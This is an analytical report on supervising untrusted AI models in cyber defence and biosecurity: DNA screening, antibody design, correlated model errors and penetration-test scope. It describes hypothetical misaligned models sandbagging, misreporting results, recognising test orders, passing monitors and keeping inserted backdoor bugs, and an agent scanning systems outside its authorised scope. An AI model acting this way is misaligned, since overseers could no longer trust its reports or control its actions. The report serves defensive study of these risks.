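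A better argument for deferral is that defenders can't yet fix all the flaws the strongest models find, so they gain little from a longer list. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects found 1,587 genuine vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of them, and by 22 May the maintainers had patched 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow down. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

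But the argument works only if the weaker model's list includes the flaws an attacker would use, which depends on how good the attackers' models are.

### How far open-weight models lag

Attackers can avoid a vendor's monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own machines. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough guide to what these attackers can do. It also shows what a hospital would lose by using a model a few months behind the best.

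In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on this test than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in cyber skills, so the 4-to-7-month range understates its lag.

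The lag in months implies a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length means the time a human expert would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, a model 4 months behind would handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, and a model 7 months behind would handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8. If the best model can reliably complete tasks that take an expert an hour, the lagging models could complete tasks that take an expert about 33 and 21 minutes respectively.

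This arithmetic is rough. In November 2025 AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, which would make the factors about 1.4 and 1.8. The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and AISI capped how much text a model could process per task, which understates what the models can do. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well above the trend before GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 was therefore probably further behind the best models of its time than a factor of 2.8 suggests.

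A model that lags behind can also fail completely on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two organisations also asked models to build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

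In December, AISI published results showing an equally sharp contrast on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says a configuration mistake gave the attacking model a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that the models would break into a well-staffed organisation's network. It does suggest that a hospital testing its network with GPT-5.6 Sol could have judged it secure when a newer model could break in.

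Weaker models come much closer to stronger ones at finding flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind on the research group Epoch AI's broader index of cyber skills. The hospital would probably lose least by postponing the search for individual flaws, and most by postponing a full test of whether an intruder could get from the login page to the patient records.

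### Weaker models that nobody has reason to trust

These lags measure a model's ability, not its intentions, so even GLM 5.2's useful work for Hugging Face didn't make it a trusted model. Extra safety training doesn't guarantee good intentions either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a preprint in which a model trained to insert exploitable bugs under certain conditions kept doing so after such training. The usual reason to trust a weaker model is evidence that it lacks the skills to deceive its users, and someone has to gather that evidence for each model.

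This makes deferral riskier over time. If the hospital can rule out deception only in models below a certain level of ability, that limit will stay fixed until researchers find better ways to establish trust, while attackers' models keep improving. If the 4.7-month doubling continued, attackers whose models started equal to the hospital's could handle tasks about 6 times as long as the hospital's model could after one year, and 34 times as long after two. The hospital would be much better off with a trusted model that always stayed 7 months behind the frontier, but the evidence needed for trust may not arrive on that schedule.

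### The attacker's advantages

Even a strong and fully trusted model may struggle if its users have to follow rules that attackers ignore. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) makes this argument about AI systems capable of taking over the world. A defensive system acts for people and organisations who are liable for what it does, so in practice it has to obey the law. A hostile system can copy itself onto hacked servers, pay people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping it.

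The law also limits where a defender can act. A private security company can protect its client's computers but has few legal ways to act against anyone else's, even if an attack comes from them. The police can do so only after someone has broken a law, and only on their own territory. An army has more freedom abroad, but using one may start a war. These limits exist for good reasons, and otto.barten and Martin point out that loosening them for defensive AI could threaten citizens.

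Supervision adds delay to these legal limits. An engineer has to read the patch written by the hospital's model, while the attacker's model can work without review. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A finished patch can also help an attacker, because it reveals the flaw it fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 used Firefox patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

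A defender also has many weaknesses to fix, while an attacker may need only one. This leads otto.barten and Martin to what they call the "single domain theorem", that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. The theorem is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that any such domain exists. They rate cyber as moderately favourable to attackers and biology as strongly favourable, though they call these estimates speculative.

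Most attacks, though, need more than a single way in. The attack on AISI's platform took five steps, and fixing the weakness behind any one of them would have broken that particular chain. If an intruder had an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice at each step, independently of the others, it would get through all five unnoticed only about a third of the time. Catching intruders this way depends on good detectors. During AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

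Biology may be less favourable to attackers than the essay suggests, for a similar reason. In an interview published by RAND, a research organisation, the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier ones. But an attacker with good information would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release a pathogen, and defenders can interfere at each stage. Having a weaker defensive model may therefore matter less when an attack requires many physical steps.

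### What defenders have in return

The best-known reply to the asymmetry argument is that defenders can see their own source code, get strong models earlier than attackers and can afford to run them for longer. The essay adds that lawful defenders have money, staff, public credibility and the authorities' cooperation.

Access to source code helps defenders, but AISI's experience shows that it can also lead to many doubtful reports. It gives them no advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. If a hospital bought its login software from a company that keeps the code private, only that company can use the advantage.

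The evidence for earlier access is better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that vetted defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's controlled release of Mythos, found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The paper was written for Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the programme as a success. It rates GLM-5.3, which arrived within about five months, as similar to Mythos in its ability to build complete attacks. Defenders therefore have to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair onto users' computers during the head start, and slow patching in May suggests that much of that time was wasted.

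If the hospital waits to use a new model until that model is as old as the attackers' models, it loses the head start that earlier access would give it. Using the newest model under supervision preserves the head start, minus the time that review takes.

More computing power helps because many searches succeed if the model keeps working. With AISI's usual cap on text, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and without the cap it also solved the sixth every time. But AISI found that recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so more computing power may not bring an older trusted model up to their level. Attackers can also buy many attempts cheaply. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, so an attacker could buy about 45 attempts by DeepSeek for the price of one by Opus 4.5.

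### Flaws shared by copies of a model

A defender can waste these advantages by using the same model for everything. Suppose one copy of a model writes the hospital's software, a second reviews it and a third tries to break in. If all three overlook the same kind of mistake, together they catch little more than one copy would alone.

Ghanem explains the problem with a formula from older research on software reliability. If the writer's and reviewer's mistakes were unrelated, the share of work with an undetected flaw would equal the writer's flaw rate times the reviewer's miss rate. In reality, one has to add the covariance of the two rates, which is positive when the reviewer tends to miss flaws in the same work where the writer tends to make them.

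In an invented example, one model writes code and another reviews it, and neither is hiding anything. The first model writes 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of them difficult, and leaves 40 flaws, all in the difficult pieces. The reviewer would miss 60 per cent of flaws in difficult code and 10 per cent in easy code, which averages 15 per cent over the whole 1,000. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, 6 of the 40 flaws would get through. But because all the flaws are in difficult code, 24 get through, four times as many.

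People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ghanem expects copies of one model to do worse, because a mistake that looks natural to the copy that wrote it will also look natural to the copy reviewing it.

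Studies of code provide some direct evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using coding agents and also found many shared failures. Ghanem hypothesises that models that write, defend and attack the same software fail together, but nobody has yet measured this.

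Research on forecasting gives an idea of how strongly models' errors can be correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean identical errors. Ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Buying models from several companies may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

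These estimates depend heavily on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the apparent excess agreement can almost disappear under a different baseline for that expectation. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict for each pair. Using two companies' models is probably better than using two copies of one model, but the hospital shouldn't count them as two independent reviewers.

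Trusted monitoring is also weaker when the reviewer shares the worker's flaws. The trusted reviewer may be an older model from the same developer, trained on much of the same data as the worker. A strong model from another company may share the worker's flaws too, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds, on three datasets, that more accurate models make similar mistakes. A weaker reviewer might make different mistakes, but it will also make more of them.

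If a real attacker uses the same model as the hospital, the shared blind spots could help the hospital, because the attacker's copy will tend to miss the same flaws. But attackers can try several models, and they need only one that finds a flaw the hospital overlooked.

Using different kinds of tools gives more independence than using different brands of model. Ghanem recommends conventional code analysers and formal proofs for the mistakes they cover. He also proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. In the invented example those rates are 60 and 15 per cent, a ratio of four, which would be a reason for the hospital to look for another reviewer. The measured ratio could still be too low, because the hospital can count only the writer's flaws that somebody eventually finds.

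## Vaccine design, treatment design and DNA screening

A new drug or vaccine usually goes through years of tests before doctors use it, while an engineer can test a repair to login software in an afternoon. An untrusted model's drug or vaccine design therefore gets much more scrutiny than its code patches would. But if a model screening DNA orders wrongly clears a dangerous one, the company makes and ships the DNA, and nobody may ever discover the mistake.

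### From a computer design to a patient

Suppose a laboratory asks an untrusted model to design an antibody against a new respiratory virus. An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular target, and this one should stick to the virus and keep it from entering cells. The model proposes 10,000 designs.

The laboratory first uses software to predict each protein's shape and how tightly it would bind to the virus, and the staff keep the 100 with the best scores. This takes little effort, but it offers almost no protection if the untrusted model runs the software, because the model could misreport the scores. The staff should therefore run the predictions themselves. Even a correctly reported score is only a prediction, and doesn't show that cells can make the protein or that the protein will work.

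The next stage is a binding test. The laboratory buys DNA that encodes the 100 designs, uses cells to make the proteins, and measures which ones stick to the virus. The test catches most of the model's errors and false claims, because a protein that doesn't bind will fail regardless of them. The staff can also check the test itself by including one antibody known to bind and another known not to. But binding doesn't prove that the protein stops infection, and the test doesn't show what else the protein might stick to in the body.

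The binding test protects the laboratory only if someone other than the model interprets the results. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), Google's Gemini model designed aptamers (short strands of DNA that stick to a target) over three rounds of laboratory work. Gemini also helped to analyse each round and work out why designs had failed. Human researchers verified the laboratory tests, the statistical definitions and the conclusions. If the model were untrusted, people would need to start this verification from the instruments' raw data, because a model that interprets its own results could promote a poor design or discard a good one.

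Cell and animal studies come next. The staff mix the antibody with virus and living cells to see whether it prevents infection, then test whether it protects animals and whether it damages their organs. Designs that bind without protecting, or that are clearly poisonous, usually fail at this stage. However, animals differ from people, and a study of a few dozen animals over a few weeks can't reveal harm that is rare or slow to appear.

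A clinical trial tests the antibody in people. Small groups of volunteers receive it first, so that doctors can look for side effects and find a suitable dose. A larger trial then compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment, often without telling patients or doctors who received which. The results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own design. Sabotage would have to survive four kinds of test to get this far, and most of them depend on physical results that the model can't alter.

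Trials still miss rare harm, which matters most for vaccines because huge numbers of healthy people take them. If a vaccine seriously injures 1 person in 100,000 and 15,000 volunteers receive it in a trial, the chance of seeing even one injury is about 14 per cent. If 50 million people then take the vaccine, about 500 will be seriously injured. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a product.

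A model that aimed to hurt patients would have to design something that passed all these tests and harmed them later. Drug developers often fail to predict how a molecule will behave in people, and a hostile model would face the same uncertainty. A far more capable model might predict these effects much better, in which case passing the tests would be weaker evidence of safety.

Trial results also apply only to the molecule the volunteers received. If a model could change the sequence sent to the factory, it could bypass the trial. The manufacturer needs to compare its product with the molecule used in the trial, using records and instruments that the model can't alter.

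The easiest sabotage would be to withhold good work. If the model leaves the best antibody out of its 10,000 designs, the laboratory will never test it. No patient receives anything dangerous, but people may die during an outbreak while the laboratory tests mediocre candidates. The laboratory can reduce this risk by asking another developer's model, or a team of human scientists, for designs against the same virus.

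### What AI-designed treatments have achieved

The published results are promising but mostly early-stage. The review *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that several groups have designed proteins that bind to influenza virus or SARS-CoV-2. These proteins might become treatments or help diagnostic tests capture the virus.

General-purpose models can now also do some of this design work. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had successfully designed protein binders against 14 targets. Such a binder has passed at most the second of the tests above, and would still need to be tested in cells, in animals and in a trial. Anthropic acknowledged that the same abilities could help people develop bioweapons, and it doesn't make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

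Other researchers have designed whole viruses that attack bacteria, which doctors might one day use when antibiotics fail. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to help produce 16 such viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that a laboratory in California claims to have given a patient an AI-created virus that targets antibiotic-resistant bacteria, though one patient can't show whether a treatment works.

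The figures of 14 targets and 16 viruses count only successes, so calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. If a model produced 20 designs for each of 14 targets and one worked each time, its success rate would be 5 per cent. A low rate hardly affects patients' safety, because the laboratory discards the failures, but it slows the work, because a laboratory can make and test only so many proteins in a week.

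Success rates could also help a supervisor notice a model that is deliberately underperforming. Suppose about 10 per cent of a model's antibody designs normally bind, but only 2 out of 100 do so for one particular virus. If this virus were no harder to design antibodies for than the others, a result that low would occur by chance about once in 500 times. The most likely explanation is that the virus is harder. But if another developer's model achieves 10 per cent against the same virus, the laboratory has a reason to investigate.

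These results show that models can design working proteins and viruses, and that laboratories can confirm that they work. None of the results came from a test of sabotage, and they provide no evidence about what the models may have left out.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories commonly buy DNA from specialised companies. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that a company learns from an order both what someone wants to make and who wants it. The company can therefore check the sequence and the customer, and stop a dangerous order before it ships. In the aptamer study, Integrated DNA Technologies ran both checks on the researchers' orders, even though the targets were harmless human proteins.

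A vaccine that a model designs is tested later, but DNA screening relies directly on the model's judgement of each order. Wrongly flagged orders are found quickly because an expert reviews them or the customer complains. A wrongly cleared order looks like any other cleared order, just as software with a flaw that the model didn't report looks like sound software. The mistake has no visible result unless somebody misuses the DNA, and even then investigators may never connect the harm with the order.

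The usual method is list-based. The screener compares the order with a database of known sequences of concern, mostly genes from controlled pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is one of these, the screener flags the order for review. Otherwise, it can clear the order. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this approach. It flags harmless genes that come from a controlled organism, and it can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely resemble anything on the list.

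AI protein design makes the second weakness more serious. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and two quite different chains can fold into similar shapes and do the same job. Design tools can already produce working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It says this is well beyond today's most advanced AI systems, but warns that it may become possible sooner than people expect.

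Function-based screening tries to predict what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles a known hazard. Software might predict the shape, binding targets and family of the protein the sequence encodes, and flag the sequence if these suggest a harmful function. Abel and colleagues think this is feasible because working proteins have to meet physical and chemical constraints, which AI models can learn.

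A longer list can't solve the problem, because too many sequences could perform the same function. Each position in a protein can hold any of 20 common amino acids, so a small protein with 75 of them has 20^75, or about 4 × 10^97, possible sequences. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 in 10^11 sequences may perform even a simple binding function. At that rate there could still be as many as 4 × 10^86 working sequences, far more than any database could hold, so a screener has to recognise what they have in common.

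Nobody can yet predict the function of every protein, and Abel and colleagues argue that screening doesn't require it. A screener only has to answer a narrower question, which is whether it can confidently rule out one particular harmful function. They propose training a small model for each such function, starting with well-studied toxins. Each model would give one of three answers:

- The sequence doesn't have the harmful function.
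- The sequence probably has it.
- The model isn't confident enough to rule it out.

An expert would review the order in the last two cases. This makes screening safer when the result is uncertain, since an unfamiliar sequence doesn't pass just because it matched nothing. It also creates more work, and if every small model flags a few harmless orders, a company that runs dozens of these models could overwhelm its reviewers. Abel and colleagues therefore want to combine the new method with existing list-based screening and move gradually towards more general models.

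*PEN-STACK* (2026) applies a similar rule earlier, while an AI agent is still designing DNA. It describes a set of tools that the agent must use. The tools run a hazard check first and provide no laboratory protocol until it is complete. If a design doesn't declare the information that the check needs, the tools mark it "unassessed" and treat it as not cleared. The check ignores any free text describing the purpose of the work, so a reassuring explanation from the agent has no effect. The check still relies partly on what the design declares, so the DNA company also needs to check the actual order.

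### How to supervise a screener

The risk of sabotage depends greatly on the type of model. A small classifier that can recognise only one kind of toxin has no obvious way to plan or deceive, and people can test it thoroughly. Abel and colleagues say such models' failures are also easier to understand. A general-purpose model that reads an order and writes a long threat assessment may understand unusual sequences better, but a company has much less reason to assume it is trying to help.

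A company can use both if it limits what the general-purpose model may decide. For instance, the model could add orders to the review pile but never remove one that another check has flagged. If it didn't flag a dangerous order, the company would be no worse off than without the model, provided that nobody had relaxed the other checks because of it. But the model then couldn't reduce false alarms, which may be the main reason the company wanted it.

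Supervisors can measure how many orders a screener misses by sending it test orders with known answers. Abel and colleagues want separate validation sets of sequences unlike those used for training, including synthetic ones that researchers have tested in the laboratory. They also want experts to probe the screeners for weaknesses. To avoid creating new dangers, they recommend using harmless stand-ins where possible.

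Suppose a supervisor sends 300 dangerous test orders and the screener catches all of them. A screener that missed 1 per cent of such orders would catch all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true miss rate is probably below 1 per cent. That estimate applies only to dangerous orders that resemble the test orders. A new kind of hazard might have a far higher miss rate, and a misaligned model that recognised the tests could catch all 300 and then let a real dangerous order through. The supervisor should therefore mix the test orders with ordinary ones and make them look alike.

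A second, independent screener could catch some of the dangerous orders that the first one misses. It helps little if both tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they rely on the same list of dangerous sequences. It also adds false alarms. If each screener wrongly flags 1 per cent of 100,000 harmless orders, the number of harmless orders that reviewers have to check could rise from 1,000 to nearly 2,000.

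The best second screener therefore works differently from the first. A list-based system and a function-based one are more likely to make different mistakes than two copies of the same model are, and the list-based system has no goals of its own. The second check also need not be expensive. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated system that keeps orders private, which matters to companies that don't want to reveal unpublished products.

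Companies that keep secure records of old orders can also screen them again whenever the software improves. This can't bring back DNA that has already shipped, but it might reveal a customer whom the authorities should contact. The company would also learn how many orders its old screener had wrongly cleared, which would be hard to find out any other way.

### The gap that Microsoft found

In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study of whether AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of toxic proteins that DNA screening would miss. Microsoft's summary reports that thousands of synthetic variants passed undetected, which shows how large an unnoticed gap in screening can be.

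The researchers had kept the finding quiet while they worked with others on a repair. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the repair took ten months, and DNA synthesis companies around the world received the improved software. The industry can therefore respond together once somebody finds a weakness. But the gap existed before anyone looked for it, and the companies' ordinary records of flagged orders couldn't have revealed it.

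The repair didn't remove the underlying problem. Abel and colleagues' paper, which appeared seven months later, still warns that a redesigned toxin may look new and unremarkable to current screening systems. Its co-authors include Eric Horvitz, who led the Microsoft project, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), which the two men wrote with staff from DNA companies and makers of screening tools, examines screening in the age of AI-assisted protein design. The developers of the free screening system also expect protein design to make it gradually less effective, although they think DNA screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years.

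This gap arose without any misalignment, because the screening software hadn't kept up with what design tools could do. A company that adds an untrusted model to its screening risks the model deliberately missing dangerous sequences, but relying only on an old list risks missing them by accident. Microsoft's study is a good argument both for using better models in screening and for testing them regularly.

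### Why hazard data is a risk of its own

A screener needs examples of dangerous sequences to learn to recognise them. A good collection would include natural toxins and altered versions that still work, but it would also be valuable to someone who wanted to cause harm. Abel and colleagues warn that research on this data could itself create a biosecurity risk unless it takes place in properly secured institutions.

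For an untrusted model, this danger is separate from the risk that it will approve a bad order. The model could screen every order correctly and still reveal what it had learned or use it for its own purposes. Unlike a stolen password, which a hospital can replace, a published collection of hazards can't be made secret again. The supervisor therefore has to control what the screener can read and send, as well as check the accuracy of its verdicts.

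Abel and colleagues suggest starting with toxins whose properties scientists have already published in detail, because a screener for these adds little new risk. For more sensitive hazards, they propose several levels of access, so that no single organisation would need all the sensitive parts. Only the developers of a screening model would work with the data, in a secure setting. Trusted DNA companies would receive the finished model, and everyone else would send their sequences to an online service and get back a result.

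This arrangement protects the examples from the companies that use the screener, but the finished model may contain some of the sensitive knowledge, so Abel and colleagues would restrict the model too. If the screener is a general-purpose model, its operator could also run it without internet access, delete its working memory after each order and let it return only "clear", "flag" or "unsure". Reviewers would lose the model's explanation, which could slow their work.

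Designers can sometimes avoid using the sensitive data. *PEN-STACK* uses public control lists that describe dangerous functions, protein families and groups of organisms, and holds no hazardous sequences. This gives an AI agent much less to leak, but such broad descriptions may make the check less precise.

Open science makes stricter control difficult. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that biological data is openly available because researchers collect it for discovery and saving lives. She supports large new projects to produce data for curing diseases, but wants tiered access, so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets with the greatest potential for misuse. Such limits could slow research, including research on vaccines. They would also affect academic laboratories more than drug companies, which already keep much of their data private.

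### Screening among RAND's nine measures

Even a very good screener can't stop every biological attack, because it checks only one step. Guerra and her colleagues proposed a broader strategy in August 2026. RAND (2026) says that no single safeguard is enough, and describes nine that could together make a serious attack much less likely:

- **Access to information and AI tools** is the aim of three measures, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems.
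- **Screening of products and customers** is one measure, which would expand checks on the materials someone could use to make a biological weapon.
- **Deterrence** accounts for three more: early warning, finding out who was responsible, and a rapid response to outbreaks.
- **Detection of misuse** covers the last two: monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

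RAND expects these measures to work differently against different attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop an individual with little money or expertise. A well-funded group or a state can often get around such barriers, but might give up if an attack would cost more or if investigators were likely to identify the attacker.

RAND has human attackers in mind, and some of the measures would help more than others against a misaligned model. A DNA company can refuse a dangerous order whether a person or an AI agent placed it, and early warning and a fast response reduce the harm from any outbreak, including a natural one. But the threat of being caught may not deter a model, and monitoring software designed to flag suspicious people might miss an agent that places orders through an honest customer's account.

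Some of the measures would take years to build, and several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have made screening central to their biosecurity policies, but that adoption worldwide is uneven. Specialists are also scarce, with IFP counting fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

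### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

RAND's managed access resembles what AI companies have begun to offer. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it launched a vetted-access programme called Rosalind Biodefense. The company pays for approved developers to use the model and helps them launch defensive products. It also gives access to selected government agencies in the United States and allied countries.

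OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names four early partners, whose work ranges from screening to vaccines:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity wants to test the model in function-based DNA screening, where it would help to analyse sequences and write threat assessments. Gary Abel, the first author of *Beyond sequence similarity*, co-founded the company, so he has a commercial interest in the method he recommends.
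- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help scientists to choose countermeasures and to connect computer simulations with laboratory results.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study new biological threats.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, will use it in work to produce vaccines faster, including for the current Ebola outbreak.

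The partners differ in how easily they can check the model. Livermore can test a proposed treatment in the laboratory, so a bad suggestion mainly wastes time. Fourth Eon may find out that the model flagged a harmless order, but it can't as easily find out that the model missed a dangerous one. CEPI has to balance checking against speed, because a study short enough to fit its 100 Days Mission can't show how a vaccine affects people after a year.

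OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) sets out the company's conditions in more detail. Partners need a defensive or public-benefit mission, relevant expertise and projects limited enough to evaluate. Government users must be authorised and must protect their data. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access, and it excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful.

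These published safeguards target misuse. OpenAI lists capability tests, access controls, monitoring, abuse investigations and model safety research, and it wants evaluations to cover both the risk of misuse and the benefits to defenders. Neither document discusses a model that might sabotage a design or deliberately approve a dangerous DNA order. However, OpenAI's August announcement of Daybreak, its programme for security work, explicitly mentioned misalignment.

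OpenAI's condition that experts review work the model has supported and validate it in the real world would help against a misaligned model anyway. For a vaccine or treatment, physical tests would decide whether the design is good. For DNA screening, an expert who reads the model's threat assessments will learn little about the orders the model did not flag. A partner that uses GPT-Rosalind for screening therefore also needs test orders and a second screener, and neither document calls for them.

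### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a National AI Biosecurity Initiative in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) puts its budget at £165 million. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million, and the other £65 million will pay for stronger surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens.

The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks are to detect threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government's launch text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and will look to provide access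 to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute AI models for biology.

The launch text describes no safeguards against misuse or misalignment of the models themselves. It says that AI creates new biological risks and could make harmful activity easier, and that the lab will work on risks that AI enables. Hindustan Times describes one of the lab's two aims as making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which again concerns misuse. Google DeepMind has two similar aims for the biosecurity programme it started in July. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the company wants to prevent misuse of its models and help others prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

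The lab has no operating record yet, and its rules may turn out stricter than the launch text. The government has promised more details about a scientific advisory committee. The lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator to prepare for emergencies and inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. That could be useful because the regulator can require the physical tests that protect patients whatever the designer intended.

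Early detection will need other checks. If the lab uses a model to look for signs of a new disease, a missed signal may delay the response by weeks, and people will learn of the mistake only once the outbreak has grown. The lab could add artificial signals to a copy of its data and count how many the model reports. It could also give the same data to two models from competing developers and have a scientist examine every case where their answers differ.

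## Telling authorised security testing from an attack

A DNA screener can sometimes recognise a dangerous order from the sequence alone. A supervisor of security work often finds it harder to recognise an attack from the action alone, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. In a penetration test, for example, a tester tries to break into a client's systems with the client's permission, so that the client can fix the weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

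Suppose the hospital asks an AI agent to test its login server. The agent begins with a scan, sending the server a series of short messages and noting which ones get an answer. The server at the next address belongs to a separate company that analyses the hospital's blood samples. If the agent scans that server too, it sends the same messages in the same order. The first scan is lawful because the hospital agreed to it, but the second may be a crime because the blood-testing company didn't.

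*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent which finds a real flaw on a machine it had no permission to test has at best done nothing useful and at worst broken the law. Security-testing agents mostly work on live systems outside a sandbox, so the harm from their mistakes falls on someone other than the developer.

A supervisor can't tell from a recording of a scan whether it was lawful. That leaves four things to check: the content of the request, the user's identity, the user's stated purpose, and the scope that the systems' owner has authorised. The first three mostly help to catch bad users, whereas checking scope also helps to catch an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest user.

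### The content of the request

Some requests are dangerous whoever makes them, such as one that describes a routine update to a hospital's backup power system but adds an instruction to delay the switch to emergency power under a certain condition. This example comes from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) by Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular. They propose judging a request by what it would technically do and ignoring the user's stated purpose, because malicious users can lie about it.

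In another of their examples, a user gives a model the credentials for an organisation's cloud storage. The user asks it to find every file whose name suggests passwords or keys, copy those files elsewhere, and then delete the past day's activity logs. Three leading models refused this request with one introduction and agreed to it with another, although both versions asked for the same actions. Linder and colleagues would instead rate the actions on five dimensions:

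| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the cloud request |
|---|---|---|
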